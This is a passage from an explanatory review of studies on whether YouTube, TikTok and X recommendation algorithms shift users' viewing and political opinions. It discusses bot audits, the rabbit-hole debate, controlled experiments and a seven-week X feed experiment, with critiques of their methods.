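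Other studies take different elements from real data. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), which has several co-authors at Meta, used real film data to set the simulation's starting point, but the researchers chose the rule for how interests change. They looked for recommenders that do well once interests have stopped changing, and theirs beat the alternatives at combining a high click rate with less harmful content. *SimUSER* (2025) uses language models as the users. In one test, a recommender showed 50 of these simulated users only action and horror films. They came to rate those genres more highly, especially after 20 pages of recommendations, and tended to rate very different genres lower. The study presents this as reproducing the exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often, and asks for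 further validation on other data. The language model may simply have learned about this effect from its training text.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) applies a measure of preference manipulation called Barrier-to-Exit to books on Amazon, using records of actual customers. Earlier researchers had tried the measure on film ratings from the academic site MovieLens. The paper argues that a non-commercial site has less reason than Amazon to influence its users, so results from one may not carry over to the other. Because the data cover only the recommenders that Amazon actually ran, the study can describe a trend but can't forecast what a new recommender would do.

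Platforms hold the data that the 2022 method needs, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* explains why outsiders have seen so little of it. Companies keep their recommenders secret, partly to stop people gaming them, and have little reason to publicise evidence that their own systems manipulate users. The paper also criticises Zhu and colleagues for treating any significant change in preference as manipulation, since many changes are harmless or welcome. It suggests that companies instead ask people what they want. Meta, for example, could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account.

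## Bots that copy YouTube viewers' histories

Researchers who can't read a platform's logs can run a bot audit, in which programs pose as users, watch videos according to a rule and record what the site recommends. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave bots the viewing histories of real people. They then compared what each person watched next with what bots with the same history watched by always following YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots watched less partisan videos than the people did.

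### The rabbit-hole debate

In the late 2010s, many people came to believe that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step from mild political videos to extreme ones. Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times in 2018 that the site might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) analysed 72 million comments and found that some people who had commented only on milder contrarian channels later moved on to white-supremacist ones. Comments can show that people moved but not why. The team also collected more than two million recommendations and found that viewers could reach extreme channels from milder ones through YouTube's channel recommendations, but not through its video recommendations.

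Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, collected eight million recommendations over 15 months, starting from about 1,000 news and information channels. By their estimate, the share that promoted conspiracy theories peaked at almost 10% in late 2018. It fell to 3% by June 2019, after YouTube announced that it would recommend less of this content, and then rose part of the way back. Neither audit accounted for personalisation, so both recorded what YouTube would recommend to a viewer whose history it didn't know.

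By contrast, Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite panel studies of real viewers in which viewing of radical videos did not increase over months or during long sessions, and closely matched what people looked at elsewhere on the web. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) attributes exposure to extremist channels mainly to resentful users who sought them out.

### Bots with invented histories

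In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 bots to look like partisans. Each bot watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds each, and then followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing 65.5% of the time for bots trained on very right-wing videos, and very left-wing 58% of the time for bots trained on very left-wing videos.

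The recommendations hardly became more extreme over successive steps. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the average for the very right-wing bots rose from 0.77 to 0.79. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of bots received at least one such recommendation. The audit also found signs of a right-wing bias, whereas another audit, which used 360 bots, was titled *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*.

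Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their bots always followed recommendations, which real people do not. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) tested the effect of users' choices in a simulation, reported in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Their recommender suggested videos that similar users had watched. Simulated users who started with one far-right video and then chose at random saw the far-right share of their recommendations rise from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users chose according to their own tastes, they never watched more extreme content than they would have without a recommender. In this simulation, extreme videos appealed to few people, so most users ignored them and the system learned to recommend fewer of them. The researchers compare the simulation to an "existence proof", meaning that it shows one way the audits and the viewing records could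 both be right.

### Four bots with the same past

Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind that simulation, took the viewing histories from the market-research company Nielsen, which recorded the desktop browsing of a panel of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. The team cut the YouTube records into histories of 120 videos and selected 125 of these histories for the main experiment.

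For each history, four bots logged in to separate Google accounts and watched the person's first 60 videos in order. The control bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one played a random video from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one played a random video from the first 15 on the homepage. Two accounts with the same history still get slightly different recommendations, so the team ran the experiment two or three times for most histories. They used more than 150 accounts and cleared each account's watch history before reusing it.

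Each video took the partisan score of its channel, which was negative for the left and positive for the right. Scores averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The team classed videos within 0.08 of zero as centrist and those above 0.16 as far-right. They then calculated:

*gap = partisan score of the person's videos − partisan score of the rule-following bot's videos*

If a person's videos average 0.20 and the bot's average 0.12, the gap is 0.08, and following the recommendations would have moderated that person's viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap "user preference" because they attribute to the viewer whatever the recommendations don't account for.

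| What the bot played | Estimated gap | Increase in the gap per far-right video in the first 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Top sidebar video | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The gaps in the table are regression estimates for a viewer with no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos among the first 60, not averages across viewers. For someone with 30 far-right videos, the predicted gap for the top sidebar video is about 0.09 larger, which is more than the standard deviation of the scores. The regression explains only 3–7% of the variation, so individual paths differed a great deal.

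For centrists, who made up about 66% of all histories, the gap was small. The 2023 preprint by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues reports an effect size below 0.2, which researchers conventionally regard as negligible. The team divided far-right viewers into three groups by how much far-right content they watched, and the gap was larger in each successive group. Far-right viewers supplied 93 of the experiment's 125 histories, because they accounted for only 1.12% of all histories and a representative sample would have contained one or two. The moderating effect therefore occurs mostly among a small minority of viewers.

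Results were similar in a separate experiment with far-left histories and in one where the bots subscribed to the person's three favourite channels. The gap stayed the same over the 60 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that viewing does not become more extreme over time. However, the gap would also stay the same if the person's videos and the bot's became more extreme by the same amount.

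The team also looked at bursts, in which someone watches several far-right videos close together. Earlier work had found that bursts predict more partisan viewing later. The gap was larger after bursts of three or four far-right videos, so the people then watched partisan videos that the recommender was not promoting. The team concludes that a burst reflects a change in the viewer. But the recommender may have supplied some of the videos in the burst, and the experiment doesn't test whether it did.

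### How quickly the recommendations change

Critics also accuse YouTube of showing people extreme videos long after they have lost interest. To test this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots copy 44 far-right viewing histories for either 30 or 120 videos and then switch to the history of a randomly chosen centrist. They counted how many videos it took for the recommendations to look like a centrist's, and called this the "forgetting time".

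The sidebar took about 30 videos to change, whether the far-right history was short or long. The homepage changed more slowly. Its average score was close to neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations remained after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the decline. According to a University of Pennsylvania statement on the study, sidebar recommendations relate more to the video currently playing, which would explain why the length of the history made no difference there.

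The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. A person who watches 120 videos in four months takes a month to watch 30. The bots also switched completely, whereas someone losing interest gradually might still click on one far-right video in five and keep getting recommendations for more. The experiment is good evidence that sidebar recommendations adapt to viewers who have already changed their habits, but it doesn't test whether the recommendations make changing harder.

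### Histories the recommender may have shaped

Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that a causal estimate requires knowing what a person would have watched without recommendations. Their control bot doesn't provide this, because it copies a person who chose videos on a site full of recommendations. Haroon and colleagues cite a figure that over 70% of viewing on YouTube comes from recommendations. The experiment therefore compares a person's usual mixture of searching, subscribing and accepting recommendations with accepting recommendations every time.

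Suppose a sidebar lists 27 videos with a score of 0 and three with a score of 0.20. A bot that picks at random averages 0.02, while a viewer who always clicks one of the three averages 0.20. In the experiment, the whole gap of 0.18 would count as the viewer's preference, although YouTube recommended every video the viewer watched.

A larger problem is that the first 60 videos may reflect a taste that earlier recommendations helped to form, and the method counts that influence as the person's own. For example, two hypothetical viewers could have the same history even though only one acquired a taste for partisan videos from YouTube. The method would treat them the same.

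| | First viewer | Second viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Score of videos they would watch if YouTube had never recommended anything | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Score of videos they watch now | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Score of the bot that follows recommendations | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gap that the experiment measures | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Shift that the recommender has caused so far | 0.18 | 0 |

The bots can't distinguish the two viewers because they have only the viewing history. Bots have no tastes to change, so the method measures only what YouTube shows to an account with a given history.

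A recommender can contribute to a change in a user's preferences even if its recommendations are moderate. In the Facebook model, users' preferences keep moving slightly beyond what the system predicts, so a bot that followed the recommendations would probably look more moderate than the user it copied, although the recommender was driving the change.

The results make it less likely that YouTube was pushing centrists towards the far right in early 2023, when the experiments ran, because the bots with centrist histories hardly drifted that way. Any large influence on the far-right viewers probably came before YouTube's 2019 changes, or through a few videos in each list of recommendations that those viewers kept choosing.

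Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that preferences and platform design influence each other in a "complex feedback loop", but later call preferences "exogenous", meaning that they come from outside the system. They state five limitations: the findings apply only to the period after 2019, the panel covers only desktop viewing, the bots ran months after the people had watched, the viewing was sped up, and scoring whole channels is imprecise. They do not list histories that the recommender has already shaped as a limitation.

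They generally reply to claims of manipulation that viewers have a good deal of control and might have watched the same videos, or worse, without recommendations. What people watch on YouTube matches what they look at elsewhere, which supports this. But people whose views YouTube had changed would probably also visit like-minded websites, so the match doesn't show which came first. Horta Ribeiro and West, who worked on both studies, had already suggested in the simulation paper that future models should let the recommender shape users' preferences.

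A copied history is also incomplete. The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and their accounts had watched only 60 videos when they split. Google may know much more about the person. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, criticises earlier studies for ignoring people's search history and their use of other Google products. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) tests one influence from outside YouTube by having bots read 20 news articles on other websites before collecting YouTube's recommendations.

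### Audits since 2025

No audit published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full design, with real people's histories and a control bot that keeps following them, but several use part of it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) duplicates TikTok accounts after a single initial run, so that the copies share a bot's history rather than a person's, and uses them to compare the controls that TikTok gives users over their feeds.

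Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024 for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). A language model decided what each account liked and whom it followed, based on one of 14 written personas. Accounts with the same persona had the same instructions but displayed a different age, gender or location, so any consistent difference in their feeds came from X's response to the profile. On average, these details made little difference to the feeds, but they did matter for some personas.

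Morosini and colleagues point out that a real user's history is a product of earlier recommendations. They avoid this problem by fixing each persona before the account sees anything on the platform. This keeps the influence of earlier recommendations out of the history, but the history no longer comes from a real person. The personas draw on surveys of Americans, whose opinions social media may already have influenced, and a persona's opinions can't change in response to what it is shown.

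*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model to control its bots. Its "personalisation drift" is a change in the feed over time, not in the user. Each account in one group of 32 watched 25 videos on a polarising topic and then spent up to an hour a day on TikTok for 15 days. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched their topic and opinion, and every cooking video. The table gives the number of videos on each topic that TikTok showed to the eight accounts interested in that topic.

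| Topic | Videos on the topic over 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds of the bots interested in vaccines, climate change and the flat earth. Pecher and colleagues call this a neutralising effect and doubt that popularity alone explains it, since vaccine videos are also popular. But the bots engaged with cooking videos as much as with videos on their own topics, which could explain why TikTok showed them more cooking. Without a control that copies a real person, the audit can't show whether TikTok was steering users away from these topics or responding to the bots' engagement.

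Results like these may also become outdated quickly. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier audits and found that their conclusions often held only for a short time. Choosing a different measure could reverse a finding. Data the team requested from TikTok suggested that the platform sometimes ignored the bots' likes and follows, so an audit can wrongly conclude that these actions don't affect recommendations when the platform never registered them.

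For *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the months between. They compared 52 people who became much more willing to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs with 286 whose views changed little. The videos the first group watched contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance than those the second group watched. Yet anger in the first group's viewing fell by 31% between the first and last quarters of the year, while they were becoming more willing to support such action. The histories record what people watched but not what YouTube offered them, so the study can't separate the recommender's influence from the viewers' own choices. Experiments that alter real people's recommendations and then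 survey them try to do this.

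## Experiments with altered YouTube recommendations

Outside researchers can't alter YouTube's ranking system. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues therefore built a video site that looks and works like YouTube. They chose the recommendations, let participants pick from them, and surveyed the participants' political opinions before and afterwards.

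The team ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans, who watched for 23 minutes on average. The site showed them more than 130,000 recommendations and recorded more than 31,000 decisions to watch, like, dislike or save a video. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), gives 125,000 recommendations and 26,000 decisions because it covers only the first three experiments.

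| Study | Issue | People recruited | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2021) | Gun control | 2,583 | Balance of recommendations |
| 2 (April 2022) | Minimum wage | 2,442 | Balance of recommendations |
| 3 (April 2022) | Minimum wage | 2,826 | Balance of recommendations |
| 4 (May 2024) | Minimum wage | 1,032 | Extremity of a fixed series of videos |

In the first three studies, the researchers dropped people who took part twice or never used the site, which left 6,044 of the 7,851 recruits.

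### Capturing and rebalancing real recommendations

For the gun-control study, the team started with one video from Fox News and one from The Atlantic. They used YouTube's public data service to collect up to 50 recommendations for each, then up to 50 for each of those, and so on, producing a network of about 78,000 videos. They kept videos about guns that lasted ten minutes or less and used a classifier to sort them by political side based on their transcripts. The classifier was right 82% of the time, so the researchers also checked many videos by hand. They reviewed every opening video and 93% of those that participants could reach at the first choice, but only 30% of those at the fourth.

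Each participant watched an opening video, picked one of four recommendations, watched it, and picked again, up to five videos in total. They had to watch at least 30 seconds of a video before skipping it. In the balanced condition, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched and two took the other side. In the slanted condition, which imitated a filter bubble, three took the same side and one took the other.

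Participants were sorted into liberal, moderate and conservative thirds by their answers about the issue in a survey a week earlier. Liberals always started with a liberal video and conservatives with a conservative one, and both groups were randomly assigned slanted or balanced recommendations. Moderates were randomly assigned both their recommendations and a liberal or conservative opening video.

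The team analysed the transcripts and found no sign of a rabbit hole, as extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. For Study 4, they therefore assembled their own series of videos. In some series the videos stayed equally extreme, and in others they became more extreme. Participants watched a series without choosing the videos, much as they would with autoplay.

Unlike YouTube's real recommendations, these depend only on the current video, not on the user's viewing history, and they stay on one subject. When the researchers followed YouTube's own recommendations from a minimum-wage video in a browser with no history, all ten paths they inspected had left the subject by the fifth step, for topics such as steak and the late Queen Elizabeth.

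No group received YouTube's unaltered recommendations, so the baseline is the balanced list. Studies 1 and 2 also included people who watched no videos, but the researchers had committed in advance to using that group only if a major news event about the issue occurred during the study, and none did.

### Half a video's difference

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often.

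Liu and colleagues note that people clicking at random would produce a difference of about 12 percentage points. The difference is this small because each list favours the side of the video just watched, so anyone who picks a video from the opposing side then gets a list that favours that side. At the first choice, 75% of the recommendations match the opening video's side. For someone choosing at random, the chance of watching a video from the opening side falls from 75% at the first choice to 63%, 56% and 53% at the next three. The average is 62%, against 50% with balanced recommendations, which is about 2.5 of the four videos instead of 2.

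On average, the slanted recommendations changed the political side of about half a video per conservative and a quarter of a video per liberal. Participants' own tastes also mattered, since in both conditions liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had clicked at random.

Slanted recommendations changed viewing time in some groups. In Study 3, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer. In Study 1, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less. Liu and colleagues suggest that their "moderates" leaned somewhat liberal, because the samples did, and may have disliked a list full of conservative videos.

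### Effects on opinions

The main measure of opinion is an average of five or eight survey answers on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted recommendations made a statistically significant difference in only two cases, both in Study 3. Conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative than those with balanced recommendations, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. Study 2, on the same issue, found no significant effect in either group. CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania lab that took part, mentions conservatives "moving slightly rightward" but not that this happened in only one study.

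Liu and colleagues show most of their confidence intervals only in charts. The one they give in numbers is the 95% interval for conservatives in Study 1, which has an upper end of 0.04. One step on a five-point question is worth 0.25, so the average would shift by 0.04 if 16% of people moved one step on every question.

They calculate that the first three studies had 80% power to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study, meaning that an experiment would find a true effect of that size four times out of five. A true effect half as large would reach significance at most three times in ten. These minimums also imply 95% intervals that extend no more than about 0.014 to 0.028 on either side of an estimate. The results therefore make it unlikely that a single session causes a large shift, at least in the average person.

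Liu and colleagues believe they would have seen an effect of the recommendations if one existed, in part because their survey picked up persuasion by the opening videos. Among moderates given slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In each of the first three studies, the estimated effect of the opening video was two or three times the smallest effect of the recommendations that the study could reliably detect.

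The comparison is less reassuring after accounting for how many videos each change affects. With slanted recommendations and random clicking, switching the side of the opening video changes the side of about 1.9 of the five videos, counting the opening one and an average of 0.9 of the rest. Slanting the recommendations changes only about 0.5. If opinions shift in proportion to the number of videos, the recommendations should have about a quarter of the opening video's effect. That is half to three-quarters of the smallest effect the studies could reliably detect. Moderates with balanced recommendations fit this pattern, since switching the opening video changed only one of their five videos and had no discernible effect on their opinions.

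Study 4 avoids part of this problem because participants watched a whole series from one side. Moderates' opinions moved modestly towards the side they watched, but the study found no difference between series that became more extreme and series that did not. Moderates made up a third of the 1,032 participants and were split among four series, leaving only about 86 per series, so the study could easily have missed a small difference.

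The slanted recommendations had almost no detectable effect on trust in the media or on hostility towards the other party. Nearly 90% of people in Study 4 said they had learned something, but the increasingly extreme series did not change how much they reported learning. In a later analysis suggested by a reviewer, the researchers looked separately at questions about how the minimum wage works, and conservatives' answers were consistent with an effect of the slanted recommendations. Liu and colleagues present this result as exploratory, and acknowledge that a new way of understanding an issue might eventually change someone's opinion.

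### Two weeks of extra news on YouTube itself

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed real YouTube recommendations without the company's help. From November 2022 to January 2023, 2,142 Americans who used YouTube more than once a week installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations and viewing for four weeks.

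In the second and third weeks, the extension also played news videos in a hidden tab for some participants, one every ten minutes while their browser was open. YouTube counted these as videos the person had watched. Half came from centrist outlets, a quarter from left-leaning outlets and a quarter from right-leaning outlets. A second group saw banners on YouTube about the benefits of news, and a control group got neither. The final analysis covered the 1,188 people who watched enough videos: 430 with hidden news videos, 422 with banners and 336 in the control group.

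The banners had no significant effect on viewing. The hidden videos did, and the table shows the averages for that group.

| | Week 1 (before) | Weeks 2–3 (hidden news videos) | Week 4 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |
| Share watched divided by share recommended | 0.57 | 1.14 | 0.46 |

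People in this group watched about one more news video per active day than the control group during the two weeks, and 0.25 more in the week after. The last row is a rough substitute for the conversion rate that Luo and colleagues measured in the sleep-video experiment. By week 4, the group was watching less news relative to what YouTube recommended than it had at the start. The extra recommendations can therefore explain the extra viewing that remained, with no sign of a stronger taste for news. However, for most participants week 4 fell over Christmas or New Year, when people may want less news than usual.

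Yu and colleagues also conclude that recommendations influence viewing more strongly than viewing influences recommendations. When the share of news in someone's recommendations rose by one percentage point, the share of news in their viewing rose by 0.16 points the next day. When the share of news in their viewing rose by one point, the share in their recommendations rose by only 0.02 points the next day.

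The gap between the two numbers probably overstates the real difference. The extension recorded about 52 recommendations for every video watched, so one day's viewing is a much noisier measure than one day's recommendations, and noise in a predictor makes its effect look smaller. The experiment also changed recommendations by adding videos to people's viewing histories, which doubled the news they were recommended within two weeks. YouTube's recommendations evidently respond strongly to a sustained change in viewing, even if a single day's viewing has little effect.

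At the end of the third week, participants answered questions about political participation, the accuracy of true and false claims, polarisation and support for democratic norms. Watching more news had no significant effect on any of these. Yu and colleagues calculate that the survey could detect very small effects on most outcomes, equivalent to a difference of less than about a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. But they tested whether people who watched more news answered differently, controlling for each person's assigned group. Because people chose how much news to watch, this test lacks the full protection of random assignment. The extra videos were also politically balanced, so there was little reason to expect them to move participants' views to the left or right.

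People did see less one-sided material. On a scale where negative numbers are left-wing and positive ones right-wing, the average slant of news and political recommendations for very liberal participants moved from −0.13 to −0.02. In nearly every group, though, the videos people watched were more one-sided than those YouTube recommended to them. The same was true of the people whose histories the bots copied.

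Yu and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks may have been too short, since the effects of media accumulate over time.

### From one session to two hundred

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem on a shorter timescale. Their experiments don't address exposure over months or years, and they can't rule out strong effects on a small, susceptible group, or that YouTube radicalised people before it changed its system. The 2023 version's title described the effects on polarisation as limited without qualification, while the published title specifies "short-term exposure".

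They also reply to the objection that 23 minutes is too short to matter. They reviewed a decade of *PNAS* experiments that exposed people to some material and then measured opinions or decisions, and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. In one, videos averaging 52 seconds shifted views on immigration and welfare. They argue that if a minute of video can do that, 23 minutes is a fair test of the claim that recommendations radicalise people.

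This is a good reply to anyone who expects large effects quickly, but 23 minutes is the total viewing time, and both groups spent it watching political videos. That is about 4.6 minutes for each of the five videos. Changing the political side of half a video changes about two minutes of viewing, which is close to the median exposure in the reviewed experiments.

A shift too small to detect in one session could still matter after many, depending on what happens between sessions. Suppose each session with slanted recommendations moves someone's opinion by 0.002 on the scale from 0 to 1, a tenth of the smallest effect that any of the studies could reliably detect. If the person keeps a share *k* of the accumulated shift from one session to the next, the total after *n* sessions is:

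*total shift = 0.002 × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)*

If nothing fades, the total shift is 0.002 × *n*. The shift may instead saturate, with each session closing the same fraction of the remaining distance to a limit, set at 0.05 in the table.

| Between sessions, the shift... | After 1 session | After 10 | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up in full | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Fades by a tenth | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
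| Fades by half | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Saturates at 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

A shift of 0.4 would move someone more than one and a half steps on every five-point question, enough to turn a neutral person into a firm partisan. A shift of 0.004 is equivalent to about one person in sixty moving a single step. All four rows start with the same first-session result, and Liu and colleagues' experiments would almost certainly show no effect in any of these cases.

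Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, told Princeton's *Research Record* that extending the findings to the longer term might require assumptions about how quickly persuasion fades (Pavlak, 2025). Liu and colleagues surveyed participants in Studies 1 and 2 again about a week after the session, but did not analyse the answers because they had found no substantial effects immediately after viewing. Those answers might still show how much of the opening video's effect on moderates remained after a week.

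Technology companies have more experience comparing short experiments with long ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that an effect seldom changes direction over time but often changes size. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision on whether to launch a new feature was the same after two weeks as after two months.

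Their examples include all three patterns in the table. A change at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after launch, but later by only 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year. Google found that the effects of such changes rose steeply and then levelled off. An effect can also change direction. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but above that of a comparison group after three months. The outcomes in these examples are all engagement or revenue, and effects on political opinions may develop differently over time. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute" for a well-run long experiment.

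Real platforms also keep learning about their users, which Liu and colleagues' site could not do because the researchers had fixed every possible path of recommendations in advance. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, YouTube was still recommending more than twice the original share of news a week after the hidden videos stopped. In the sleep-video experiment, a one-week boost changed people's feeds for weeks. If the system responds to a small change in someone's viewing by recommending more of the same, later sessions could have larger effects than the first. None of the rows in the table accounts for this possibility.

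A larger version of the same experiment would be impractical. The smallest detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting an effect of 0.002 instead of 0.02 would take a hundred times as many people, or roughly 200,000. Liu and colleagues already had trouble finding enough people for such a time-consuming study, and warn that detecting smaller effects under controlled conditions may never be possible.

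The alternative is to change people's real feeds for longer so that any effect has time to build. If the shifts add up in full, ten sessions would be enough to reach 0.02. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment of this kind on X with 1,256 participants. Showing people more or fewer posts hostile to the other party changed their feelings towards that party by two points on a 100-point scale.

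## Seven weeks with X's algorithmic feed

Platforms rarely let outside researchers change people's feeds for weeks, but X, formerly Twitter, made this possible in 2023 by letting users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. The "For you" tab showed posts that an algorithm picked and ordered, including some from accounts the person didn't follow. Without X's involvement, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid Americans to stay on one tab for seven weeks and then asked about their politics.

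### Two experiments in one

In July 2023, the polling firm YouGov recruited participants who said they used X at least several times a month. In a first survey, the researchers asked which feed each person already used and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that feed and answering a second survey in August or September. About a fifth dropped out, at almost the same rate for both feeds, and 4,965 finished.

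| Feed before the study | Assigned to chronological | Assigned to algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 626 | 580 |
| Algorithmic | 1,841 | 1,918 |

Each row is a separate experiment. Everyone in the top row was using the chronological feed beforehand, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of turning the algorithm on, while the bottom row shows the effect of turning it off.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that let the researchers check, 89% were on the assigned feed. The main results group everyone by assigned feed, including people who didn't keep to it. Estimates for the people who complied were very similar.

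### Opinions after switching on

The table shows answers from people who began on the chronological feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) |
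| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) |

The last row means that people who switched were 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. The issues in the second row include inflation, immigration and crime. Unlike the other rows, the second is an average of individual scores. These run from zero to one in steps of a third, which suggests that each score is the share of a person's top three issues that Republicans stress. If so, the 4.7-point difference is equivalent to about one person in seven swapping one of their three issues.

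All four intervals exclude zero, though some only narrowly. Because a study with many questions will produce some differences by chance, the researchers also combined all the answers about policy and current events into one index. People who switched scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on it (0.04 to 0.21). A shift that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

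Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on partisanship or on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. On an index combining the two, the difference was −0.004 standard deviations, and the reported P-value implies that the true figure is within about 0.04 of zero. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that views on current issues change quickly, while political identities may take much longer than several weeks to change.

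The researchers asked about policy and current events only in the second survey. They can therefore estimate the induced shift from the gap between the groups, but not how far either group's opinions drifted over the summer. The people who switched may have moved right, or they may have kept the same views while those on the chronological feed moved left.

Republicans and independents account for most of the shift, and Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers call this difference only indicative, because the sample is too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

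### What the algorithm showed people

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts that each person would see under each setting, whichever feed they were using. This gave the researchers both feeds for the same person at the same moment. They used a language model to sort the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
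| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed also had far more likes, 13,212 on average against 2,781. The algorithm favoured conservative posts over liberal ones, but liberal posts still outnumbered them by nearly two to one. Posts from news organisations fell much more than conservative posts rose. Switching feeds changes all of this at once, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the conservative posts, the activists, or the drop in news.

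The conservative tilt predates Elon Musk's ownership of the platform. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily users whom the company had randomly assigned to a chronological feed. The study, which did not measure opinions, found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, also compared the platform's two timelines. They found less news in the algorithmic one, but thought the algorithm might have a moderating effect on the news that remained. Users' attitudes were less affected than their behaviour.

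### Nothing changed after switching off

People who began on the algorithmic feed showed no significant differences on the same questions. The intervals below are approximate, calculated from the reported P-values.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 80.5% | 78.9% | −1.6 (−4.2 to 1.0) |
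| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress | 43.3% | 44.3% | +0.9 (−1.2 to 3.1) |
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.4% | −1.0 (−3.6 to 1.6) |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 (−3.9 to 2.3) |

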